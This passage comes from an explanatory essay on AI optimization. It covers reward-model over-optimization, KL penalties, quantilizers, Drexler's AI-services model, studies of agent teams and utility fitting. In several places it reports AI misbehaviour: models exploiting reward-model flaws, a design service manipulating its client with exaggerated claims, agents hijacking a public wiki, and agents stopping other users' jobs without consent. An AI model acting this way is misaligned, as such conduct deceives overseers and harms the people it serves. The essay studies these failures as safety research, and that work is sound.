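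The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. Then one option in 1,000 has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100. If the true value is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, it practically never exceeds 10, so nearly every option with a score above 100 has an error above 90. The table gives the average true value of an option picked at random from the highest-scoring ones. The average across all options is 0.

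| Options selected | Bits | True value with normal error | True value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Top 0.1% | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 19.9 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, mild selection works almost as well as it does with normally distributed error, but strong selection loses nearly all of the gain.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of options above a score threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*,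 likewise prove that Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure, and find that optimizing the measure can be counterproductive when that tail is long.

The assumption that error is independent of true value matters, because without it a proxy can fail even when neither distribution has a heavy tail. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad options, but for options with a true value between −1 and 1 it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value, yet the options with extreme scores are almost all mediocre ones with large errors, because an error of 7 is far more common than a true value of 8.

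In the heavy-tailed example, the selected options are about as good as ordinary ones. Whether that is a disaster depends on how good ordinary options are. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points. The baseline is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which the world takes an arbitrary state at every step. It is typically far below the baseline, because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings and have evolved to suit them. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people slightly below the baseline. An agent causes a catastrophe when it takes people much of the way from the baseline down to orthogonal value.

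Selecting among a chatbot's answers wastes some computing power if the selected answers are no better than its ordinary ones. But if a powerful agent can choose among all physically possible arrangements of the world, and its choice is unrelated to what people want, it may well choose one in which people can't live.

### Over-optimization in language models

Researchers have measured how far they can push learned proxies before the results get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic experiment. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled which answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.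 They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

- for best-of-n, d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d).

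α reflects the early gains, and β reflects the losses that eventually overtake them. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The score would return to its starting level at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

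Normally distributed, independent errors cannot explain the decline, since the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy might keep giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length had stopped helping.

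Larger proxies and more data both delayed the decline in the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. When Gao and colleagues replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter language model with one of 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger model did not over-optimize more. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable systems automatically exploit a proxy more. But they compared only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, so the trends might not hold for models that can.

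They also found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. A developer who knows how much divergence is safe for one method therefore knows little about how much is safe for the other.

Some newer training methods adjust a language model directly to people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but over-optimization still occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

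The latest experiments measure how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidate answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score it achieved at any amount of selection.

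This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so developers need much more data for a modest improvement. In the idealized model behind the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels, and also when Aouad and colleagues reweighted all the answers by their proxy scores instead of picking the best one. With the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits about as well as its square root, but the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons.

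The theory gives developers a rule of thumb: let the divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing less misses improvements, and allowing more risks over-optimizing. But the theory doesn't by itself produce the fall in gold scores seen in experiments. The proxy in its proofs gives each answer its expected value given the data, so maximizing it can stop improving the expected result but can never make it worse. The fall therefore depends on reward models that are overconfident about unfamiliar answers.

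Aouad and colleagues cite several studies indicating that pessimistic scoring or combining several reward models can reduce over-optimization. One is a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues on selecting answers at inference time (when a trained model is in use). According to the title of one of the earlier studies, combined reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

All these experiments use another model's judgment as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out the further gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. A falling gold score also shows only that answers have become worse than they were at the peak, which is far less severe than a catastrophe in Marklund's sense.

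### Putting a price on divergence

Developers often limit over-optimization by penalizing a model during training for diverging from its original version. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to score well on a reward model based on people's judgments. A common objective is the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model, so a larger λ keeps the trained model closer to the original.

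This problem has an exact solution. If the original model gives answer y with probability p₀(y), and the reward is r(y), the best new probability is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective for any distribution p as λ ln Z minus λ times the divergence of p from p*. The first term is fixed, and the second is smallest when p equals p*.

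Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. It gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, with reward 0, and a good answer 9.99% of the time, with reward 1. One time in 10,000, it gives an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model, with reward 5. With a penalty of λ = 2, the best policy exploits the flaw about 0.1% of the time. With λ = 1, it does so 1.3% of the time, and with λ = 0.5, 57% of the time. A modest change in the penalty can turn a rare fault into the model's usual behaviour because the best policy weights each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ).

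Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty, although they suspect this result is sensitive to the training settings. Marklund and colleagues use the same kind of penalty in what they call Goldilocks' Law, the finding that even a poor proxy can do some good under limited pressure. Their theorem assumes that some default policies are better than others. It shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but a developer would still have to find them.

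A penalty on divergence can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a system can then achieve an arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily small divergence. In the earlier example, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. If the system raises this to one in 100 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 15 and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 tries, the average reward still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The system can therefore keep the reward and incur almost no penalty by aiming for rarer and more extreme errors.

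Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but their result is milder than the name suggests. If the true value has a light tail, such a small divergence leaves its average close to where it started. People gain nothing from the optimization but aren't necessarily worse off. The outcome would be worse if the rare, high-scoring actions could do enormous harm.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the penalty works as intended. As developers reduce it, the true value rises, and it rises without limit if it has no upper bound.

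To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) and the other called Starling (7 billion). Starling's scores for 16,000 passages written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would add only 0.026 to the average reward, and the string is so improbable that this would produce a divergence of about 13 nats.

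These tests suggest that the errors have light tails, which makes Gao's falling curves puzzling. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors are not independent of true value, since text that exploits a flaw in the reward model also tends to be bad. But they did not search every possible string, so they may have missed heavy tails. They also note that training may never find the policies their proof describes, even where those policies exist.

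Capping the reward would rule out this failure but can create another. If a stock-trading AI system's reward is capped for both profits and losses, the system has no reason to avoid losses far beyond the cap. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing changes in the situations a system brings about, not only in its choice of actions. This would deal better with small changes in behaviour that have large effects, but Kwa and colleagues argue that the weakness they found applies to this penalty too.

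### Quantilizers

In the three-answer example, the penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more common the exploit can become. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that sets such a limit, called the quantilizer. It chooses an action in four steps.

1. It starts with a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each possible action.
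2. It ranks the actions by their expected utility according to the proxy.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

*New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system asked to reduce cancer rates. A maximizer might do this by increasing deaths from another disease. A quantilizer based on human behaviour is unlikely to, because people rarely try this.

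Taylor's main result limits the expected harm that the proxy leaves out. The quantilizer keeps a set of actions with total base probability q and gives all others zero probability. The new probabilities must sum to 1, so each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm, which is each action's probability times its harm, added up over all actions, is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, even one the designer has never thought of.

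Suppose that a person's action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000. A maximizer would cause the disaster every time if the disastrous action happened to score highest. Over 1,000 independent choices, however, the quantilizer's chance of at least one disaster could reach 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%, compared with 0.1% for the person. (These figures are upper limits, which the quantilizer reaches only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%.)

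Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy under such a limit, since no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility as measured by the proxy. *Mild optimization* explains that a quantilizer in effect plans against an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as the expected loss from the status quo stays within a limit. The adversary can make an outcome terrible without exceeding the limit if that outcome is very unlikely by default, so spreading the choice over many good outcomes is safer than aiming for a single one.

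How small q should be depends on how much the designer could gain. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary behaviour has an expected hidden harm of 0.01 in the same units.

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
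| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Each halving of q raises the score by less than the previous one but doubles the possible harm. The best guarantee in the table comes from mild selection, at less than 6 bits.

### What a quantilizer needs

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If actions drawn from it cause disasters one time in 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause one every time. A base distribution can also be unsafe in less obvious ways. One critic compared a quantilizer to a perfect optimizer that must specify its plan in a short string of bits. If the base distribution consists of random computer programs, a short string could be enough to specify a dangerous one.

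A safe base distribution would also help make the design stable. A satisficer has no reason to avoid building a maximizer, but a quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is rare under the base distribution. With a base probability of one in a billion and q = 0.01, the chance is at most one in 10 million per choice. This protection would disappear if the base distribution came from people who routinely ask powerful AI systems to optimize things for them.

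Quantilizers can also fail on long tasks. MIRI's summary mentions that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For one way this could happen, suppose a disaster takes three steps, and a person would take each of them 1% of the time, independently of the others. The person then causes the disaster once in a million tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take all three steps with certainty if each ranked highest when its turn came. The 9.5% figure above assumes that one choice can't set up another in this way. The designer could have the system quantilize whole plans, which would restore the limit of one in 10,000, but the system would then have less than 7 bits of selection for the entire task instead of for each step.

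That may be too little for hard tasks. If random draws from human behaviour would produce a cure for a disease only once in a billion tries, finding it this way takes about 30 bits, or a q of about one in a billion. With q that small, the bound would allow the one-in-a-million disaster to happen every time. *Mild optimization* raises a similar worry that if good long-term outcomes are very unlikely by default, a quantilizer would aim for something less good.

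A better base distribution could reduce the amount of selection needed. A language model that imitates skilled people will succeed more often than one that imitates average people. But *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on using such models as the base, warns that the actions of very capable agents are riskier to draw from, and that some might come from misaligned or deceptive agents.

The post also argues that quantilizers might not be competitive. Finding one answer in the top 0.1% takes about 1,000 tries on average, for a gain of only 10 bits, so a developer might do better to train a larger model for longer. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimize freely, not to improve on imitation. They agreed that the amount of computation matters but suggested training a second model on the selected answers to avoid repeating the search each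 time.

Competition doesn't always favour the strongest optimization. Over-optimized chatbots write worse answers, so a company that notices has a commercial reason to stop near the point where answer quality peaks. The danger is greater when the harm is slow or hidden, or falls on other people. A company that judges its system by the proxy may then see only rising scores, and a rival that holds back will appear to be falling behind.

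## AI services: capability without a single maximizing agent

Satisficers and quantilizers are designs for a single system that pursues a goal with some restraint. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) asks whether very capable AI has to be a single goal-pursuing system. He describes a future in which a large collection of services, each doing a limited job on request, provides everything people might want from a superintelligence. He calls this model comprehensive AI services. If he is right, capability need not bring lasting goals (premise 3) or an open-ended search for the best way to achieve them (premise 4).

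### Bounded tasks

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. His main example is translation, where the system takes in one text and returns another. Knowing more about history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations, so a superhuman translator might know more about the world than any person does, but its task would still end when it finished translating the text.

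A narrow task can still be dangerous. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The task therefore needs limits on time and resources as well as on subject. A chess program that has two minutes and one processor for each move gains nothing from planning to build a larger computer next year.

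Under such limits, Drexler argues, stronger optimization can make a system safer. A car optimized for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Likewise, if developers penalize computing time and side effects, the best translation system uses no resources on anything but translation. But if the developers leave something out, the system may sacrifice it to reduce what they do penalize, like the machine that burned the furniture to save electricity.

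The services together would have general intelligence, even if no single system did. They would eventually cover nearly every task people want done, including developing new services. Someone who needed a service that didn't exist could ask for it, and other services would help specify, build, test and improve it.

### Automating AI research

Drexler thinks AI could improve just as fast without the kind of machine described in many accounts of superintelligence, one that rewrites its own code, becomes better at rewriting it, and soon escapes human control. AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything. Separate services could do these jobs and improve AI without any system modifying itself. For example, one service might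 find a faster way to train networks, a second might use it to train a better chip designer, and the new chips might speed up the first service's next experiments.

Human oversight would not have to slow this loop down because, as Drexler points out, people can set the aims of research and monitor it from outside without taking part in every step. They would be much more closely involved in turning the results into products that act in the world. Ngo sees a parallel with Drexler's work on nanotechnology, in which Drexler advocates manufacturing with atomic precision instead of machines that copy themselves.

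This model includes agents as one kind of product among many. A self-driving car perceives, plans and acts, but it doesn't have to learn as it drives. Its maker can collect data from thousands of cars, train a new version centrally, test it and send it out. Drexler contrasts this with an agent that keeps rewriting itself in pursuit of its own broad goals. He thinks such an agent would be harder to build, more dangerous, and no more useful than a full set of services. Still, advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and he thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it.

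### Why rational parts need not form one maximizer

Drexler thinks there is an extraordinarily weak case for the claim that a large enough collection of intelligent services would amount to one agent with one utility function. His argument can be set out in five steps.

1. We can treat a single service as a rational agent and ask that its choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. A system can satisfy the axioms trivially.
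3. This remains true however much the system knows.
4. A very intelligent system can have a bounded goal.
5. A group of rational agents need not maximize any utility function.

A system violates the axioms only if its choices conflict with every possible utility function. A system can't violate them if it never acts, acts only once, or is indifferent between all outcomes. A translator can be a fixed function from one text to another, and more knowledge changes its translations without giving it preferences that could conflict. Shah showed that almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so calling the translator a maximizer doesn't show whether it has plans.

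The claim about bounded goals comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People often cite the thesis to argue that a superintelligence might care only about something worthless. Drexler points out that it also allows a superintelligence that cares only about finishing the job it is given. This shows that such a system is possible, but not that training will produce one.

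Game theory supports the view that a group of maximizers need not act like a single maximizer. Suppose two services share a computer, and each can run a light job or a heavy one. If both run light jobs, each scores 3. If only one runs a heavy job, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both run heavy jobs, each scores 2. Whatever the other does, each service gains a point by running the heavy job, so they both end up with 2 when they could both have had 3. A single agent that cared about both scores would never choose two heavy jobs. Each service maximizes its own score, but the pair doesn't maximize anything that rises with both scores, much as Bales's board lacked consistent preferences even though each of its three directors had them.

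One reader asked whether this would still hold if the agents considered that similar agents tend to choose alike. Two copies of the same model might each reason that they will both pick the same job, and so both pick the light one. Drexler recommends using many systems with different knowledge, training and roles, which makes collusion harder. A single defector can ruin a plot that needs every system's cooperation, and a fixed function can't negotiate with the others.

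Drexler also objects that treating the group as one agent hides a client's ability to ask one service what is wrong with a competitor's plan.

These arguments show that a collection of services need not behave as one maximizer, but they don't rule out that one could. Drexler grants that someone could deliberately assemble services into a unified agent, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident, as it did when evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ones. He also says there is no sharp line between a safe service and a dangerous agent.

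### Designing and building a hospital

Drexler describes how engineering design and medical research are structured under his model. The same structure can apply to building a hospital. Suppose a city's health board wants one near a river.

1. The board talks to a service that turns its wishes into a technical specification. The service asks how many patients the hospital should treat and whether it must stay open during a flood.
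2. Several design services propose buildings, simulate them and score the results. Competing services look for faults, such as poor fire escapes.
3. A service that predicts what people will object to flags problems the board may not have thought of, such as wards without windows.
4. The board compares the remaining designs and approves one, or sends them all back.
5. Other services order materials, schedule the work and control machinery, each with its own budget and deadline. Any major change to the design needs the board's approval.
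6. Human inspectors use further services to help them check the building before it opens.

At the fourth stage, the board might see these designs.

| Design | Cost (millions of dollars) | Minutes from emergency room to surgery | Beds usable in a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 400 | 3 | 150 |
| Low building on high ground | 460 | 5 | 280 |
| Tower with raised power supply | 480 | 3 | 280 |
| Group of small buildings | 490 | 6 | 250 |

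The services can reject the group of small buildings, because the low building is cheaper, quicker to cross and better in a flood. To rank the other three, they would need to know how much money a minute or a usable bed is worth, and Drexler would leave that judgment to people. So no service needs a utility function that covers everything the city cares about. No service has the overall goal of getting a hospital built either, since the designer's task ends with a design and the purchasing service's with a delivery.

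A design service might still be rewarded for manipulating the board. Suppose its score is the benefit of its proposal multiplied by the chance that the board approves it. An honest proposal would bring a benefit of 80 but has only a 50% chance of approval, so it scores 40. A worse design would bring a benefit of 60, but exaggerated claims give it a 90% chance of approval, so it scores 54. Drexler suggests scoring each design by the benefit it would bring if the board chose it. The designs then score 80 and 60, and exaggerated claims don't raise either score. He warns that competition could undo this remedy, because a developer whose success depends on demand has a reason to sell whatever advice customers find most appealing.

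### The case for agents

Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, came to see much of Drexler's model as common sense, but he did not understand why Drexler expected so little pressure to build agents. Several people referred him to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs, which provide information and leave the actions to people, for two reasons. Agents are faster and cheaper because they can act without waiting for a person to approve each step. They will also be more intelligent because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run, how long to think and when to use outside software. An agreement to build only tools would therefore be unstable, since anyone who broke it would gain an advantage.

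Drexler accepts that AI will take over decisions in which speed is critical, such as missile defence and high-frequency trading. But he argues that any system capable of making excellent strategic decisions could instead suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose between them. For example, a health board loses little by taking a week to decide on a hospital. One reader guessed that human checks on an AI project to cure cancer might delay it by hours to months, and thought most people would accept the delay.

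His reply is less convincing when the aim is to make money. As another reader pointed out, services may meet the needs of the productive economy, but a person who wants more dollars in a bank account could gain a great deal from an agent that pursues them without supervision. In Drexler's own example of the danger, a system with internet access and the goal of maximizing the flow of money into an account might bet that a share price will fall, and then crash a power grid.

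Gwern's point about intelligence is easier to fit into Drexler's model. A research service can decide which documents to read next and when to stop, all within one request. It acts as an agent only until it delivers its answer. Gwern's point would count against Drexler's model if the best results required goals that outlast the task.

Another objection is that a single network trained directly on the final result may outperform a system assembled from parts. Drexler replies that general ability covers many tasks with different inputs, outputs and measures of success, so it is hard to see what single result a developer could train for. He also thinks that specialized parts learn things a single network would miss. For example, a child chasing a ball is rare in driving data but common in playground data, which developers could use to train a separate model of human behaviour. Language models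 have since weakened this reply by showing that a single training task, predicting text, could teach one network a very wide range of skills.

Alexander also doubts that specialized training can prepare a system for tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense drawn from experience in thousands of areas. Drexler agrees that some services will need broad knowledge, but denies that broad knowledge requires broad goals. A planning service can produce a long-term plan and stop, and people can revise the plan as circumstances change.

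Alexander suggests that if a system acquired such broad abilities by competing in simulated worlds, the process might resemble evolution and produce agents with drives of their own. Drexler replies that a system can learn human-like skills without human-like life goals, and that developers could use what it has learned to build smaller systems without the dangerous parts. He concedes that this kind of training carries special risks. They disagree about what training does in practice, and neither argument settles the question.

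Dividing work into services does not stop a service from over-optimizing its own proxy. The hospital's structural designer might search until it found a building that stands up only in the simulator, just as chatbots can learn to give worse answers that a reward model scores highly. Drexler would have independent services check the design. If three reviewers each miss a flaw 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases, but if they tend to miss the same flaws, that rate could be as high as 10%. A bad hospital design would do less damage than an AI takeover, but a system with a bounded task can still cause a disaster if it controls something important enough, like the power grid in Marklund and colleagues' example.

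Another critic thinks the division into services can't work, because either the services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, or one of them becomes so generally intelligent that the whole problem of aligning it with human goals returns. Drexler answered that he had never assumed a service's intelligence must be limited. He expects very intelligent systems to find it hard to collude when they have different roles and check one another, so on this view safety depends more on keeping the checks independent than on keeping each system narrow.

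### Drexler's model after language models

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. Looking back in 2023, Drexler thought his abstract model still fitted reality well, although the technology had turned out very differently from what he had expected. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes the report more strongly for neglecting foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many uses) and giving the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task.

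Drexler conceded that language models had significantly weakened his claim that a single general system would be harder to build than a set of services. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and he considered their development likely. He did not find this reassuring, because a language model can imitate many kinds of people and, depending on the prompt, might carry out a small task or propose a plan for world conquest. But he also saw evidence for his view that intelligence doesn't require goals, since these models had learned a great deal about the world without striving for anything in it. With suitable prompts and further training, a general model could still perform a limited role.

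Drexler had already adapted his proposal to the new technology by the time he wrote this retrospective. In *The Open Agency Model*, some models generate a variety of proposals, others criticize them and help people select one, and separate agents carry it out. Drexler argues that merging planning, decision-making, action and auditing into one opaque process would have disadvantages and simplify nothing. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* suspected the opposite might be true, and added that Drexler was attacking a straw man, since even a single general AI would probably have several components.

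Drexler still emphasizes roles in his later writing. In a June 2025 post listed in his *AI Prospects*, he describes being a generalist as one more specialized role in a larger system. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) returns to the idea that people misjudge AI because every intelligence they knew before AI was a product of biological evolution.

### The forecast in 2026

By late 2026, companies were selling general models as services, and the same models were working as agents on long tasks, alone and in teams. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes groups of agents as the standard way to run long projects and divide up work. Some coding tools include teams of agents that share a task list and message one another. Many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. According to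 one forecast, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would write more than 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of the year.

Drexler was right that people would get powerful AI by buying help with tasks, and that large projects would divide the work among many instances. He was wrong about how specialized the underlying models would be, and he underestimated the demand for agents. Gwern's economic argument has been more accurate about that demand. But most of the agents people pay for work on tasks that end, so their popularity doesn't show that customers want a system with permanent goals of its own.

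Giving agents a bounded task has not always kept their effects bounded, either. Paliskara and colleagues mention a group of OpenAI agents that hijacked a public wiki while working on a security task. The agents in a team are also often copies of the same model, which makes them less independent than the varied services Drexler envisioned.

### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model to test whether dividing a project among agents makes the result safer. Both received the same projects, one of which was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the program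 could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients within the budget, but 28 of the 100 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to sacrifice one goal for the other. In each team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and assigned each to a different coder.

The teams' programs missed more patients than a single agent's did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with the other two models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So developers can't use a model's capability, or a team's results on a different task, to predict how safely the team will work.

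Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The agents tended to stay within their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. (Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts. It knew how each run had ended, which could have biased it, but it had to support each finding with a quotation.)

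These failures look very different from those of a maximizer that pursues its goal too hard. The agents mostly respected the limits of their tasks, as Drexler hoped services would, but no agent was assigned to make sure the whole program was safe. Builders could make the same mistake with the hospital if one service checked the wiring, another checked the oxygen supply, and nobody checked whether a fault in one could cause a fire in the other.

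Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the instructions emphasized safety. This is a warning for designs that depend on critics, but the reviewers ran on the same model as the coders, so the study didn't test the more varied critics that Drexler recommends. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent that had the authority to fix any part of the program. It brought most teams close to or above the single agent's level of safety, although teams running on Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar benefit when teams wrote business proposals with Claude Opus 4.1, where an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

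Paliskara and colleagues studied a different division of labour, in which each agent serves a different person. They compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one of their four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the team achieved 30% of the best possible total value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents in larger teams never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share that acted at least once fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

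Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than comparable runs without it, so scoring runs by total value would have rewarded this behaviour. These teams illustrate Drexler's point that agents serving separate goals need not act as a single maximizer, but in this setting the users as a group would have been better off with the coordinator.

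Delays also caused failures. In another setting, agents placed a group order or booking in which one person had a special request, such as paying a larger share so that others could pay less. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the request reached that agent's working context in time in only 47–67% of those runs. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases but prevented the agent from checking out until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without this change.

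Separate agents did not always need a coordinator to do well. At a simulated clinic with a full calendar, they had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 71% to 95%, while teams with a coordinator but without those instructions reached 84%. Neither study tested whether agents would seek power or resist human control, so the results concern everyday coordination failures, not catastrophe. Many of the remedies for those failures also require someone with authority over the whole system. A company can appoint a lead for its own team of agents, but when agents from different owners meet on a public platform, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint one.

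## Consistency: what has been measured in current models

Experiments on single models bear more directly on premises 2 and 3 than the coordination failures of teams do. The experiments are easy to misread because researchers have used "coherence" for at least three different properties. Suppose a company has a language model book its staff's travel. The model's preferences are consistent if it ranks the same flights in the same order however the question is worded. Its errors are consistent if it would repeat any wrong booking on every other attempt. It persists in the task if it is still working on the booking after a hundred steps, a broken website and a change of dates.

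A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it may rank flights consistently but lose track of the booking halfway through, or finish every booking but rank flights differently when someone rewords the question. Only consistent preferences resemble the coherence that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

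In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question about ten times and also swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely the model was to choose each outcome in a pair.

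They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain these probabilities. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the kayak Φ(1) = 84% of the time. A single list of means and variances has to account for every pair, so the fit will be poor if a model usually prefers the kayak to the horse, the horse to 10 dollars and 10 dollars to the kayak.

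The fit improved steadily as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires, and to valuing a situation by the outcomes it leads to. For example, if a good ending is worth 1 and a bad one 0, a starting point with a 70% chance of ending well should have a utility of 0.7.

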